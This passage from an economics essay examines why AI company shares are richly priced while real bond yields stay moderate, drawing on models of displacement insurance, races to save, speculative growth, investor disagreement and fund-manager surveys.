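This scenario becomes harder to believe as growth gets faster. If the economy grew at 30% a year and ordinary savers' consumption still grew at 2%, their share of total consumption would fall below a tenth of its starting level within ten years.

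This older research explains low yields better than it explains high share prices. In *Drifting apart*, the existing stock market loses value when displacement speeds up, and this risk accounts for about a third of the equity premium. Gârleanu and Panageas (2022), in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, also conclude that more disruption makes existing listed shares riskier, raises demand for safe assets and lowers real interest rates. Fear of displacement can make AI shares expensive only if the listed AI companies are among the winners. So far they have been, but the biggest winners could be companies not yet founded.

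### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) applies the idea to AI in a model with two groups. Typical households trade listed shares, and their willingness to pay sets the prices. AI owners hold private stakes, such as founders' shares, that households can't buy. This second group also includes people who will start AI companies later.

In this model, each year there is a chance p of a "singularity", in which total consumption jumps by 50% but the households' share of it halves. Their consumption therefore falls by 25% (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). Their risk aversion, γ, is 4, so an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to them as before (0.75^(−4) ≈ 3.2).

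AI companies pay 15% of all listed dividends before the singularity and 32% after it. Total dividends grow 1.5-fold, so AI companies' dividends rise 3.2-fold and other companies' dividends rise only 1.2-fold. A dollar of AI dividends today becomes $3.20 in the singularity, which is worth as much to a household as $10 in an ordinary year. A dollar of other dividends becomes the equivalent of $3.80.

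The next table shows the effect on prices, assuming no risk of extinction. The first row and last column are calculations from Chen's parameters, because the paper prices only shares.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price-dividend ratio, AI shares | Price-dividend ratio, other shares | Safe real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 12.8% |
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 12.5% |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 11.5% |
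| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 10.4% |

At a yearly chance of 1%, AI shares cost about twice as much relative to their dividends as other shares do. Other shares become more expensive too, because their dividends also rise when households most need the money.

The safe rate comes from the price a household would pay for a bond that returns one unit of consumption next year:

1/(1 + r) = 0.96 × 1.02^(−4) × [(1 − p) + p × 0.75^(−4)]

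The 0.96 represents impatience, and the 1.02 represents ordinary growth of 2%. When p is zero, r is 12.8%. When p is 1%, the term in square brackets rises from 1 to 1.022, and r falls by 2.4 percentage points. Since the chance of a singularity is the same every year, yields on bonds of all lengths fall by the same amount.

A safe real rate of 12.8% is implausibly high. It comes mostly from multiplying ordinary growth by a risk aversion (γ) of 4, which is also why the simple rule is unreliable for predicting the level of rates. The size of the fall also depends on risk aversion, and would be only 0.8 percentage points at γ = 2.

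The direction of the change depends on who gets the money. If households kept their share of the same 50% jump in consumption, a 1% yearly chance of it would raise the safe rate by 0.9 percentage points. AI shares would then cost about 9.1 times their dividends and other shares about 8.8 times, both slightly cheaper than with no chance of the jump.

Chen's model can explain these prices without investors being very worried or expecting much growth. A 1% yearly chance of a 50% jump adds half a percentage point a year to expected growth. That is far from what most people in this debate imagine as transformative AI, so these prices only weakly constrain beliefs about growth.

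The risk of extinction weakens the effect, because neither shares nor bonds would be useful if everyone died. If a fifth of singularities wiped out humanity, AI shares would cost 1.7 times as much as other shares relative to dividends, and the safe rate would fall by 1.7 percentage points instead of 2.4. The two effects on the safe rate would cancel out, leaving it unchanged, if about two-thirds of singularities caused extinction.

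### How seriously should we take the paper?

AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of *Hedging the Singularity*. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote a specification, a set of tests and the preface, and fixed a few errors by hand after the agents had drafted and revised everything else.

In the preface, Chen reports that the paper's Proposition 3 is incorrect as written. It states that households who can't insure themselves may choose to block AI development even when a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, but this holds only without extinction risk. Chen attributes the mistake to the specification, though the agents that were supposed to catch such errors missed it. The share prices don't depend on Proposition 3, and redoing the calculation gives the same price-dividend ratios.

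I worry more about the returns. Insurance usually costs more than it pays out on average, and investors in this model similarly give up some return to hold AI shares. At a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares have an expected return of 7.3% a year, compared with 9.9% for other shares and 10.4% for a safe bond. Investors therefore knowingly accept about 3 percentage points a year less on AI shares than on bonds. Some people may buy Nvidia as insurance against losing their job, but it's hard to believe that most of the money in AI shares belongs to people who expect to earn less than they would from Treasuries.

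Chen's evidence for the price gap is also imprecise. The Nasdaq Composite has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but both indexes contain many AI companies, and part of the difference comes from faster earnings growth. An insurance premium should raise the price investors pay per dollar of earnings. These multiples are high, but they didn't rise in the first half of 2026, when AI shares rose because earnings grew.

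### A race to invest or a race to save

Fear of losing out can also push interest rates up, depending on what people do with their savings. The economist Caleb Maresca has written one model in which this fear raises rates and another in which it lowers them.

Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI eventually replaces all human workers and growth jumps to 30% a year. Households gain control of the AI systems, and the wages people used to earn, in proportion to the capital they own when the technology arrives. A household with 10% more capital than another gets 10% more of the AI labour, so each household wants to own more than others by then.

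Bonds carry no claim on future AI labour, so they have to pay more interest than capital earns from production. Suppose capital earns 3% a year from production, and its claim on future AI labour is worth another 7%. If bonds also paid 3%, everybody would try to borrow at that rate to buy capital. The bond rate has to rise to about 10% before anyone is willing to lend.

Maresca solves the full model with two sets of forecasts for when transformative AI arrives, one based on the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates and one on the forecasting site Metaculus.

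| | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race for AI labour | 3.1% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| AI labour goes in proportion to capital | 9.9% | 16.3% | 12.2% | 12.5% |

Without the race to save, growth expectations raise long rates but hardly affect the one-year rate, because the technology is unlikely to arrive within a year. The race affects both rates. Every household saves more to get ahead of the others, but because they all do it, they give up consumption without gaining an advantage.

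The size of the effect isn't believable. Households in the model start out saving about 80% of what the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. The 30-year real yield was about 3% in August 2026, so very few bond investors can be acting on a belief like this.

In Maresca's later paper, mentioned earlier, the safe rate falls to near zero. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the equity premium widens from 6% to over 20% as growth rises from 2% to 11%.

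The result reverses because every household can buy capital in the first model, but only some can in the later one. There, people who live on their wages and can't invest in risky assets "increase their savings in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", as quoted in The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher*. They can only put these savings into safe assets, which drives the safe rate down. Maresca doesn't think the second result refutes the first, and describes the two papers as bracketing the theoretical possibilities.

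The first result also assumes that holding bonds doesn't help people compete for control of AI. If control went to people with more wealth of any kind, including bonds, investors wouldn't need extra compensation for holding bonds. Bonds and capital would then earn the same return, and the extra saving would push that return down.

Real workers fall between the two models. Most can buy an index fund on their phone, but many have little to invest or keep their savings in the bank. Maresca's later model fits the small moves in bond yields better than Chen's, because in it AI lowers yields only slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

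The model does less well on share prices. With a safe rate near zero and an equity premium of 20%, investors require a return of 20% on shares. If dividends grow at 11%, the formula P = D/(R − g) gives a price of 11 times dividends. Before AI, a premium of 6%, growth of 2% and a safe rate of, say, 2% would give about 17. The calculation is crude, because dividends may grow faster than the economy when profits take a larger share of it. But a big equity premium makes shares cheaper, so the model can't explain by itself why AI shares are expensive.

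The two low-yield models therefore differ on why people hold AI shares. In Chen's model, worried workers buy the shares as insurance and accept a low return. In Maresca's later model, the worried workers can't buy shares, and the people who own them expect a high return for taking the risk.

### Can the owners' savings pay for the boom?

In Caballero (2026), *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, low interest rates come from capital owners' savings. Workers own nothing and spend all their wages. Owners spend a smaller fraction of their wealth as they get richer, so when income shifts from workers to owners, the economy saves more and the interest rate eventually falls.

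Normally, each additional machine earns less than the one before because the number of workers is limited. AI can do the workers' jobs too, so in Caballero's model companies can keep adding computers and ordinary machines together without the return on capital falling, until they run into limits such as data or computing power.

The economy can therefore settle either with little capital, no AI and high interest rates, or with a lot of capital, a lot of AI and low interest rates. The figures below are calculated from Caballero's baseline parameters.

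| | Little capital, no AI | Much capital, full use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1 | 3.5 |
| Output | 1 | 1.72 |
| Wages | 1 | 1.18 |
| Workers' share of income | 67% | 46% |
| Interest rate | about 1.4% | around zero |

Wages stagnate while companies install AI, then rise above their starting level. Workers fall far behind the owners but, unlike savers in Chen's scenario, they don't end up poorer.

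Investors' expectations determine whether the economy moves from the first state to the second. If investors become optimistic, share prices jump above the cost of building new capital. Companies then build more, owners get richer and save more, and the interest rate falls. Lower rates make future profits worth more today, which justifies the high share prices that started the boom.

If investors lose confidence partway through, even without bad news about the technology, share prices fall, companies stop building, and the economy gradually returns to where it began. The pessimists then turn out to be right as well. This is why Caballero thinks high AI valuations could be both justified and fragile.

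Interest rates stay high at first and drop sharply only once the owners have become much richer. Early in the boom, companies use resources to build capital, and people put off consumption. Their consumption then grows quickly as it catches up, which keeps rates high under the usual rule.

Caballero calls this "a possibility argument" and doesn't claim that today's share prices are rational. The mechanism also works only if building capital is neither too easy nor too hard. Share prices would never rise far above the cost of new capital if companies could expand instantly, and only absurdly high prices would get companies to expand if it were very difficult.

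Some evidence supports the claim that inequality raises saving. *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that rising income inequality has increased demand for US assets since 1950, as have an ageing population, foreign buyers and slower productivity growth. But it also finds that the supply of assets eventually began to rise sharply, partly because the government borrowed more. If governments and AI companies issue enough new bonds and shares to absorb the owners' savings, the interest rate needn't fall.

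### What should happen over time?

The models make different predictions about the order of events.

| Model | AI shares | Safe yields as the belief spreads | Safe yields later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Rise at once | Fall at once, at all maturities | Stay low while the risk remains |
| Maresca, race to invest | No change in price, but much more capital | Rise to 10–16% at one year | About 35% once AI arrives |
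| Maresca, race to save | Equity premium rises to over 20% | Fall slightly at all maturities | Near zero |
| Caballero | Jump, stay high, then return to normal | Stay high | Fall sharply |

Chen's model fits the rise in AI shares but not the rise in yields. The 10-year real yield rose by 1.4 points between November 2022 and mid-November 2026. If the perceived chance of a singularity had gone from zero to 1% a year over that time, the model implies that yields should have fallen by 2.4 points, so deficits, the Federal Reserve and other forces would have had to raise them by 3.8 points. At γ = 2, those forces would have had to raise yields by only about 2.2 points, which is easier to accept.

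The early stage of Caballero's model looks a lot like 2026, with high share prices, a building boom and fairly high interest rates. The model contains no risk, so if investors expected low rates after the boom, forward rates for those years would already be low. But the implied real rate for years 10 to 30 has roughly doubled since November 2022. Either investors don't expect rates to fall later, or they think the fall is more than thirty years away, or other forces have pushed forward rates up enough to mask it.

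Daily price changes should help to separate the explanations. If investors buy AI shares and bonds for protection against the same event, both should become cheaper when that event seems less likely, so bad news for AI shares should raise yields. In the AI scare of mid-October 2026, long Treasury yields fell instead. But Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields typically fell after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024, as they should if investors feared displacement.

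These moves are hard to interpret because bad news for AI companies is not always good news for workers. For example, a report that data centres are losing money might lead investors to expect lower profits without changing their minds about whether AI will take their jobs.

### Can't the winners trade bonds too?

The argument so far assumes that only worried savers set the price of bonds. But owners who expect AI to make them several times richer would want to borrow from those savers to spend some of their future wealth now, and would pay a higher interest rate to do it.

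In one version of Chen's model, AI owners consume 30% of the total before a singularity and 65% of a larger total after it, so their consumption more than triples. If they had the same preferences as everyone else, they would borrow at any rate up to 13.9%, while households would lend at 10.4%. If the two groups could trade freely, owners would borrow until the gap closed, at a rate between the two. The fall of 2.4 points is therefore probably too large.

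People who expect AI to make them rich can't always borrow against that wealth now. People who will found AI companies in 2035 can't borrow against those companies today. A founder whose wealth is all in private shares can borrow against them, but lenders will worry that they won't be repaid if the company fails.

Owners may also want safe assets for themselves. In the model of *Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline*, a shrinking group of shareholders owns a growing share of the country's capital. As inequality rises, these shareholders carry more debt and business risk, so their consumption swings more from year to year. They then want more safe assets, and real interest rates fall. Concentrated wealth can therefore lower the safe rate in this model even though the rich are free to trade bonds.

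### Are workers already insured?

Many workers own shares through a pension, so they would get some of the gains from the AI that displaced them. A household that spends $60,000 a year would lose a quarter of that, or $15,000, in Chen's singularity. Each dollar of AI dividends would become $3.20, a gain of $2.20, so to offset the loss the household would need extra AI shares that paid about $6,800 a year beforehand. At 26.5 times dividends, those shares would cost about $180,000.

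Pension savings are rarely all in AI companies. Dividends on the whole market rise by only half in the singularity, so the same household would need about $460,000 in an index fund on top of its existing savings, which few workers could afford.

Households couldn't all buy more AI shares, because somebody else has to sell every share they buy. Most of the extra demand would therefore raise prices. Chen assumes the extreme case, in which household consumption falls by 25% whatever happens to the shares people own. A model that calculated the fall from households' actual holdings would probably give a smaller one, particularly for people with large pensions.

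The bond purchases of people with large pensions matter most for interest rates. A retired couple with $2 million in an index fund and Treasuries can't lose their jobs to AI. If AI raises the value of their shares, they get richer, and by the usual rule they should want a higher return on their bonds. Young workers have the most to fear from AI, but they usually own very few bonds.

### Would governments share the gains?

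If savers expect the government to compensate them, they have less to insure against. Chen considers taxing AI owners' consumption after a singularity and giving the proceeds to households. When the tax rate is 20%, the government wastes 10% of the proceeds.

If households consume 70% of the total beforehand, a 20% tax would leave them almost where they started instead of 25% worse off. At a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, the tax would return the safe rate to 12.8% and lower the price-dividend ratio of AI shares from 26.5 to about 12. A 10% tax would still reverse about 70% of the fall in the safe rate.

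Redistribution gets easier as the boom gets bigger. In Chen's most extreme case, total consumption rises tenfold, but households' own consumption halves without help, and AI shares have no finite price in the model because people value the insurance so highly. A 30% tax would make the same households 3.5 times richer than before, even if the government wasted over a quarter of the revenue. They would then have no reason to fear the boom, and the ordinary growth argument would apply to them again, so a chance of a boom should raise bond yields.

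Investors may not trust governments to tax AI owners and share the money with voters. The richest owners could move abroad or use their wealth to influence elections, and a government would have to pass the tax after the owners had become extremely powerful. But someone who expects tenfold growth and still wants to lend at 3% for thirty years has to believe that voters will get almost none of the gains.

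## Do share and bond prices reflect different investors' beliefs?

The investors who expect tenfold growth may own the AI shares, while different investors, who expect nothing unusual, may be the ones buying thirty-year bonds at 3%. Economists call this market segmentation, meaning that different investors set the prices of different assets and few move money between them.

The evidence supports a weak version of the claim that share and bond prices reflect different investors' beliefs. Investors disagree widely about AI, and they change their holdings far less than their beliefs would justify. But many of them own both shares and bonds, and few of the people lending at 3% seem to expect explosive growth.

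### How optimists can set a share price

Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when short selling is difficult, a share's price mostly reflects the optimists' views. Investors who think the share is too cheap can buy it, but those who think it is too expensive and don't own any have to sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later.

Suppose a company has 20 million shares. Optimists value a share at $150 and pessimists at $50. Each group wants to own a million shares for every dollar the price is below its valuation, and to short a million for every dollar the price is above it.

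| | Optimists hold | Pessimists hold | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| With short selling | 60 million | −40 million | $90 |
| Without short selling | 20 million | 0 | $130 |

Suppose investors value a share at $100 on average. If the optimists' valuation then rises to $200 and the pessimists' falls to zero, the average is still $100, and with short selling the price stays at $90. Without short selling, the price rises to $180. Growing disagreement about AI could therefore raise AI share prices even if investors became no more optimistic on average.

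J. Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in 1978 that a share's price can exceed even the highest value any investor puts on its dividends. Suppose two groups both think a company's future dividends are worth $100 a share. Both expect next year's news to lead one group to value the dividends at $120 and the other at $80, but they don't know which group will have the higher valuation. Whoever owns the share next year can keep it or sell it to the other group, so it will be worth $120 either way. Ignoring interest, both groups will therefore pay $120 today for dividends they value at $100.

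José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong later traced this kind of disagreement to overconfidence. In their model, each group of investors trusts its own reading of the news too much, so opinions keep diverging and high prices come with heavy trading.

Treasuries are easy to borrow and sell, so investors who think they are too expensive can push the price down. Bond yields should therefore roughly reflect what investors believe on average, while AI share prices could be closer to what the most optimistic investors believe.

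The argument works best for private AI companies, whose shares are hard to sell short. It is weaker for Nvidia or Alphabet because their shares are easy to borrow, though many pension and mutual funds have rules against short selling. It is also weaker because pessimists own no shares in Miller's example, whereas the largest AI companies are among the largest in the S&P 500, so millions of people with no view on AI, or a pessimistic one, own their shares through index funds.

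### Who has to buy bonds?

A pension fund that owes its members fixed payments in 2056 may buy bonds that mature that year, whatever it expects from AI. Dimitri Vayanos and Jean-Luc Vila built a model around such buyers, who stick to a "preferred habitat" of maturities. Other traders profit by moving between maturities, which links long yields to expected short-term rates. But these traders dislike risk and have limited money, so strong demand from pension funds can keep long yields below the level that growth expectations alone would imply.

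The next table shows who owns US government debt. The figures for all Treasuries come from the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's *Trends in demand for US Treasury securities* (2026), and those for TIPS from the US Treasury's *TIPS Issuance, Demand, and Level of Supply* (2023).

| Holder | All Treasuries, September 2025 | TIPS, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investors | 33% | 40% |
| Federal Reserve | 14% | 22% |
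| Money market funds | 12% | – |
| Households, including hedge funds | 11% | in "others" |
| Mutual funds and ETFs | 8% | 17% (TIPS funds only) |
| Banks | 7% | in "others" |
| State and local governments | 6% | in "others" |
| Pension funds | 2% | in "others" |
| Insurers | 2% | in "others" |
| Others | 5% | 21% |

The TIPS column gives segmentation some support. Central banks and other official foreign investors held 24% of TIPS, which with the Federal Reserve's 22% makes nearly half the market. These institutions buy bonds to manage reserves or carry out monetary policy, so their purchases tell us little about AI. (The foreign figures date from 2021, and the Federal Reserve has shrunk its total Treasury holdings since.)

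The Treasuries column provides less evidence. Pension funds and insurers together own only about 4% of Treasuries. Their share of long bonds is probably larger, but the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee thinks company pension plans have largely finished the move into bonds that followed 2022, when rising interest rates left them fully funded.

Other buyers who pay little attention to price have also retreated. The Federal Reserve's share of Treasuries fell from 26% in 2021 to 14%. Since 2023, private foreign investors have added $1.3 trillion of Treasuries, while official ones have added only $0.1 trillion. The private investors care more about price and prefer longer bonds. If price-insensitive buyers had been holding long yields down, their retreat may also have contributed to the rise in the 30-year real yield since 2022, even if no one expected faster growth.

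No comparable breakdown exists for AI shares, since official US statistics don't separate shares in AI companies from other shares. But the owners of AI shares and bonds must overlap a lot, because a typical retirement fund holds both an S&P 500 index fund and Treasuries.

### Small flows and weak reactions

Share prices can also move a long way without much change in anyone's beliefs. Suppose investment funds own all the shares in a country and always keep 80% of their money in shares and 20% in bonds. They hold $80 of shares and $20 of bonds, and a saver gives them one more dollar. The funds try to buy more shares, but nobody else has any to sell. They can get back to 80% only if share prices rise until their shares are worth $84, next to $21 of bonds and cash, so the extra dollar adds $4 to share values.

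Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated that each dollar that moves into US shares raises their total value by about $5. At that rate, about $5.4 trillion of extra demand could account for the whole $27 trillion gain in AI companies' value. The amount needed is probably larger, because investors swap one company's shares for another's more readily than they swap shares for bonds. If the money came out of bonds, bond yields should have risen, so flows explain high share prices better than they explain low yields.

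Prices can depend so much on flows only if few investors trade against them. *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2019) found that most investors don't. The researchers surveyed clients of the investment company Vanguard every two months from February 2017 to June 2020 and matched the 46,419 responses to what each person owned. The average respondent had over half a million dollars at Vanguard.

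People who expected higher returns on shares held only slightly more of them. Each extra percentage point of expected return went with 0.7 percentage points more of the portfolio in shares. Under the standard formula, an investor should put a fraction (expected extra return)/(γσ²) of the portfolio into shares, where γ is the investor's risk aversion and σ is the standard deviation of yearly share returns. If γ is 4 and σ is 20%, an extra point of expected return should raise the portion in shares by 6.25 points.

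Two clients whose forecasts differed by ten percentage points would differ by only seven points in the percentage of their money held in shares. One might expect an AI boom and the other a crash, yet they would own nearly the same mix of shares and bonds. Attentive, confident investors who traded often in tax-advantaged accounts responded to their own forecasts about three times as strongly as the average investor.

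Giglio and colleagues also found that lasting differences between individuals accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in beliefs, while changes in the average belief over time accounted for about 5%. Age, wealth, gender and location did little to explain who was optimistic. People whose views of growth changed were no more likely to trade, but those who did trade did so in the direction their new views implied.

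This evidence predates the AI boom, but it makes pure segmentation less plausible. Among ordinary investors, AI optimists probably own plenty of bonds and pessimists probably own plenty of AI shares.

### What do people expect from AI?

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Halperin, asked economists, AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions) how fast the US economy would grow. The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth. "Rapid progress" means that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

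| Group | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These medians are all far below 30%. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2.5% gives a safe real rate of about 3.5%, or a little less after subtracting population growth. That isn't far above the actual 30-year yield of about 3%, so bond investors who accept that yield don't need to be unusually sceptical of AI and may just agree with the median economist.

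The gaps between groups are also too small to explain the puzzle. If AI experts rather than economists set bond prices, the 2045–49 forecasts would raise the rate for those years by half a percentage point at γ = 1.

Individuals within each group disagree much more. Assuming rapid AI progress, the top tenth of the AI experts' combined forecast distribution covers growth of 10% a year or more. A wealthy minority with such views could help set the prices of private AI companies, but it would struggle to buy enough of Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet to set their share prices.

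Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they expect very capable AI to have different economic effects, and less because they expect AI to progress at different rates. On average, economists gave moderate or rapid progress by 2030 a 61% chance, but they still forecast ordinary growth. The economists' reasons include slow adoption, an ageing population, and shortages of chips, energy and data centres, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

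Some things that keep growth slow also raise AI profits. A chip shortage limits how much AI can add to output, but it lets a chipmaker charge more for each chip. Someone who expects capable AI, lasting shortages and 2.5% growth can sensibly own both Nvidia shares and thirty-year TIPS.

Professional fund managers seem to think in similarly ordinary terms. *Why fund managers are ‘uber-bullish’ despite AI concerns* (Baxter, 2026) reports that managers in Bank of America's monthly survey were highly optimistic in February 2026, more so than at any time since June 2021. According to Investment Week, 36% of the managers saw good prospects for an economic boom, while 42% expected stagflation, a mix of weak growth and high inflation. "Boom" here means above-trend growth, which could be 3%.

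Fund managers' holdings don't closely follow their opinions. In November 2025, 53% of managers thought AI shares were in a bubble and a record 63% thought shares worldwide were overvalued, according to The DESK's *Investor Demand*. Yet interactive investor reported that the percentage of managers holding more equities than usual exceeded the percentage holding fewer by 34 points. If the 63% and 34-point figures describe the same managers, at least 30% of them thought shares were overvalued but hadn't cut their holdings below normal. This may be sensible, because managers whose clients compare results with an index can lose those clients by missing a rally.

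### Why don't investors trade on the difference?

If AI share prices and bond yields came from incompatible beliefs, investors who hold both shares and bonds could profit by selling whichever asset they thought was overpriced. Many do compare the two. In October 2026, 37% of fund managers said a 10-year Treasury yield of 6% would make them move money from shares to bonds, and 19% had already started, according to JRJ's *美银调查：超配科技股的基金经理比例升至37%，创逾六年来新高* (2026).

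A month later, the net percentage of fund managers with more technology shares than usual had fallen from 37% to 12%, the largest monthly cut since June 2006, and managers had also shifted towards bonds, as John (2026) reported in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*. The 169 managers in that survey watch both markets and look after $461 billion. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reported that the percentage of managers who named an AI bubble as the main risk rose from 23% to 34%, while the percentage who named a disorderly rise in bond yields fell to 13%, from over 30% in September and October.

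The usual reply is that betting on a contradiction is risky, slow and hard to finance. An investor who thinks the 30-year real yield should be 6%, about what Chow and colleagues' model gave, might sell short $100 million of 30-year TIPS at a yield of 3%. The table shows the result if the yield changes soon afterwards.

| New yield | Value of the bonds | Short seller's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
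| 6% | $59 million | +$41 million |
| 4% | $83 million | +$17 million |
| 2% | $122 million | −$22 million |

The potential gain is large, but a one-point move the wrong way would wipe out $20 million of collateral. Waiting can also be costly, because the short seller has to pay the interest and inflation adjustment on the borrowed bonds and earns only a short-term rate on the cash.

The return on a bet against TIPS depends heavily on timing. The 10-year real yield fell from 2.41% in October 2023 to 1.84% in November 2025, so anyone who bet against 10-year TIPS at the start would have been losing money two years later, in the middle of an AI boom. A bet against the 30-year TIPS sold in February 2026 would have done much better. Its yield rose from 2.473% to 2.973% by the August auction, where buyers paid about 88% of the bond's inflation-adjusted principal, according to Enna. That half-point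 rise cut the price by about a tenth.

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that such risks are worse for people who manage other people's money, because clients withdraw their savings after a loss and force the manager to close the trade just when it looks most attractive. An investor who waits for transformative AI to arrive faces another problem. By then they may be very rich or dead, and the winnings would be worth little to them in either case. The bet makes most sense for someone who expects other investors to change their minds within a few years.

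This reply is convincing about hedge funds that borrow to bet against long bonds, but much less so about investors who already own them. Those owners can sell a 30-year bond and buy a 2-year one without borrowing or risking a call for more collateral. Households, mutual funds, ETFs and private foreign investors own nearly $10 trillion of Treasuries. Some of that belongs to index funds and hedge funds that hold bonds for other reasons, but if the owners thought explosive growth was coming, selling a fraction of the total would be enough to move long yields.

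Investors may act only weakly on their beliefs, which can explain some of their inaction. Suppose they expect the 30-year real yield to drift from 3% to 6% over ten years. That would lower the bond's expected return by about 4 points a year. If they responded to expected bond returns as weakly as Vanguard's clients did to expected share returns, they would cut their long bonds by only about 3% of their portfolios. If they expected the same rise within a year, they would cut them by nearly 30% of their portfolios. Weak reactions could therefore keep mild or distant expectations of transformative AI from affecting bond prices much, but they can't plausibly do the same for a widespread belief that it will arrive in the next few years.

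### What would count as a contradiction?

Share and bond prices are inconsistent if no single set of beliefs, risk preferences and income shares could justify both. In the earlier example, the same discount factor m, 0.90 in a boom and 1.06 in a slump, gave a price of 0.98 for a safe bond and 0.964 for a share that paid 1.20 in a boom and 0.80 in a slump.

Now suppose the share costs 1.05 and the bond still costs 0.98. With the same values of m, the bond price implies a 50% chance of a boom and the share price implies an 87% chance, so no single belief fits both prices.

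But the contradiction depends on m. Suppose ordinary savers miss out on the boom, so that an extra dollar is worth as much to them in the boom as in the slump, and m is 0.98 in both. The bond then costs 0.98 whatever the probability of a boom, and the share price of 1.05 implies a 68% chance of one, so a single belief fits both prices. With no limits on m or on beliefs, any share price between 0.784 and 1.176 would fit. Above 1.176, an investor could make a riskless profit by selling the share and buying 1.2 bonds.

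So prices alone can't reveal a contradiction, except in the rare case of a riskless profit. Finding one otherwise requires outside evidence about what people believe, how much risk they tolerate and who receives the gains. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, describe the same difficulty in identifying a bubble. They propose measuring how far a price exceeds its estimated fundamental value, as log(price) − log(fundamental value). Because fundamental value is an estimate, any test for mispricing also tests the analyst's model of what the asset is worth. In Miller's example, an analyst who thinks the $130 share is worth $90 gets a gap of 0.37, while one who agrees with the optimists that it is worth $150 gets −0.14.

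Even without a contradiction, one of the markets could be wrong.

| Diagnosis | What it means | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Share bubble | AI shares cost more than their future profits are worth | AI profits disappoint while the economy grows normally, and buyers admit they were counting on selling at a higher price |
| Bonds underestimate AI | Long yields are too low for the growth that is coming | Growth speeds up across the whole economy, and long yields rise only afterwards |
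| Contradiction | No defensible set of beliefs, preferences and income shares fits both prices | A mix of shares and bonds makes money in ordinary times, in a shared boom and in a boom that leaves savers behind |

An investor who expects AI companies to earn extra profits worth 4% of GDP in an economy growing at 2% can accept both today's share prices and today's bond prices. It would be much easier to argue that the two contradict each other if AI companies had gained $100 trillion in value. At the same 7% required return and 2% growth, that gain would require about $5 trillion of extra profit a year, or 15% of GDP, which is more than all US companies earn now. It would be hard to believe that AI companies could earn that much while the economy grew at an ordinary rate and the government let them keep the money.

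A bubble in share prices is more plausible. Wang and Chen find bubble-like pricing in private model developers, AI applications with thin profits, and speculative data centre projects. They think the prices of the largest listed suppliers are better supported, and cite Nvidia's record quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion. The November survey also suggests some doubt among shareholders. John reported that a record 38% of managers thought companies were investing too much, and *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reported that only 16% wanted companies to spend more.

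A crash wouldn't by itself prove that AI shares had been in a bubble. Share prices also fall when reasonable expectations turn out to be wrong, and in Caballero's model a loss of confidence can make pessimistic forecasts come true. Ordinary price-earnings ratios wouldn't rule out a bubble either, because the earnings may be temporary, as Goldman Sachs has warned. The most useful evidence would be the profits of AI companies' customers and the rental price of older chips.

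Whether bonds underestimate AI depends on how much growth capable AI would bring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that AI will outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, most likely around 2047. That works out to roughly a 40% chance by 2047, or about 2.4% a year. If this milestone brought explosive growth, long real yields should have risen by about 2.4 percentage points, by the rule of thumb. The 30-year yield has risen by about 1.4 points, and other forces probably caused part of that rise.

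If the milestone brought growth of only 4% or 5%, today's yields would need much less correction. The same forecasters may also underestimate how fast AI is improving. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. But by late 2026, models were already often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Economic growth over the next few years will be a partial test of whether bond investors have underestimated AI. The median economist expects growth of 2.5% a year for 2025–29, and 3.3% if AI progress is rapid. Several years of growth well above 3.3%, with broad productivity gains and a 30-year real yield still near 3%, would be good evidence that they have. If AI progressed rapidly but growth stayed at 2.5%, that would suggest bond investors had understood the economy better than the people who expected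 explosive growth.

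## What do the two markets do when new AI models are released?

An event study is a quicker test than waiting for several years of growth figures. It compares how prices move around particular news with how they move at other times. When a developer releases a new AI model, investors learn something about how fast the technology is improving, and prices should change within days or weeks.

The rule for the safe real rate implies that a surprisingly good model should raise real yields, by making investors expect faster growth or worry more about extinction. On average, yields have instead fallen around major releases.

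### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi studied releases of flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These four appeared most often near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi preferred releases to earnings reports because earnings reports also contain news about a company's finances.

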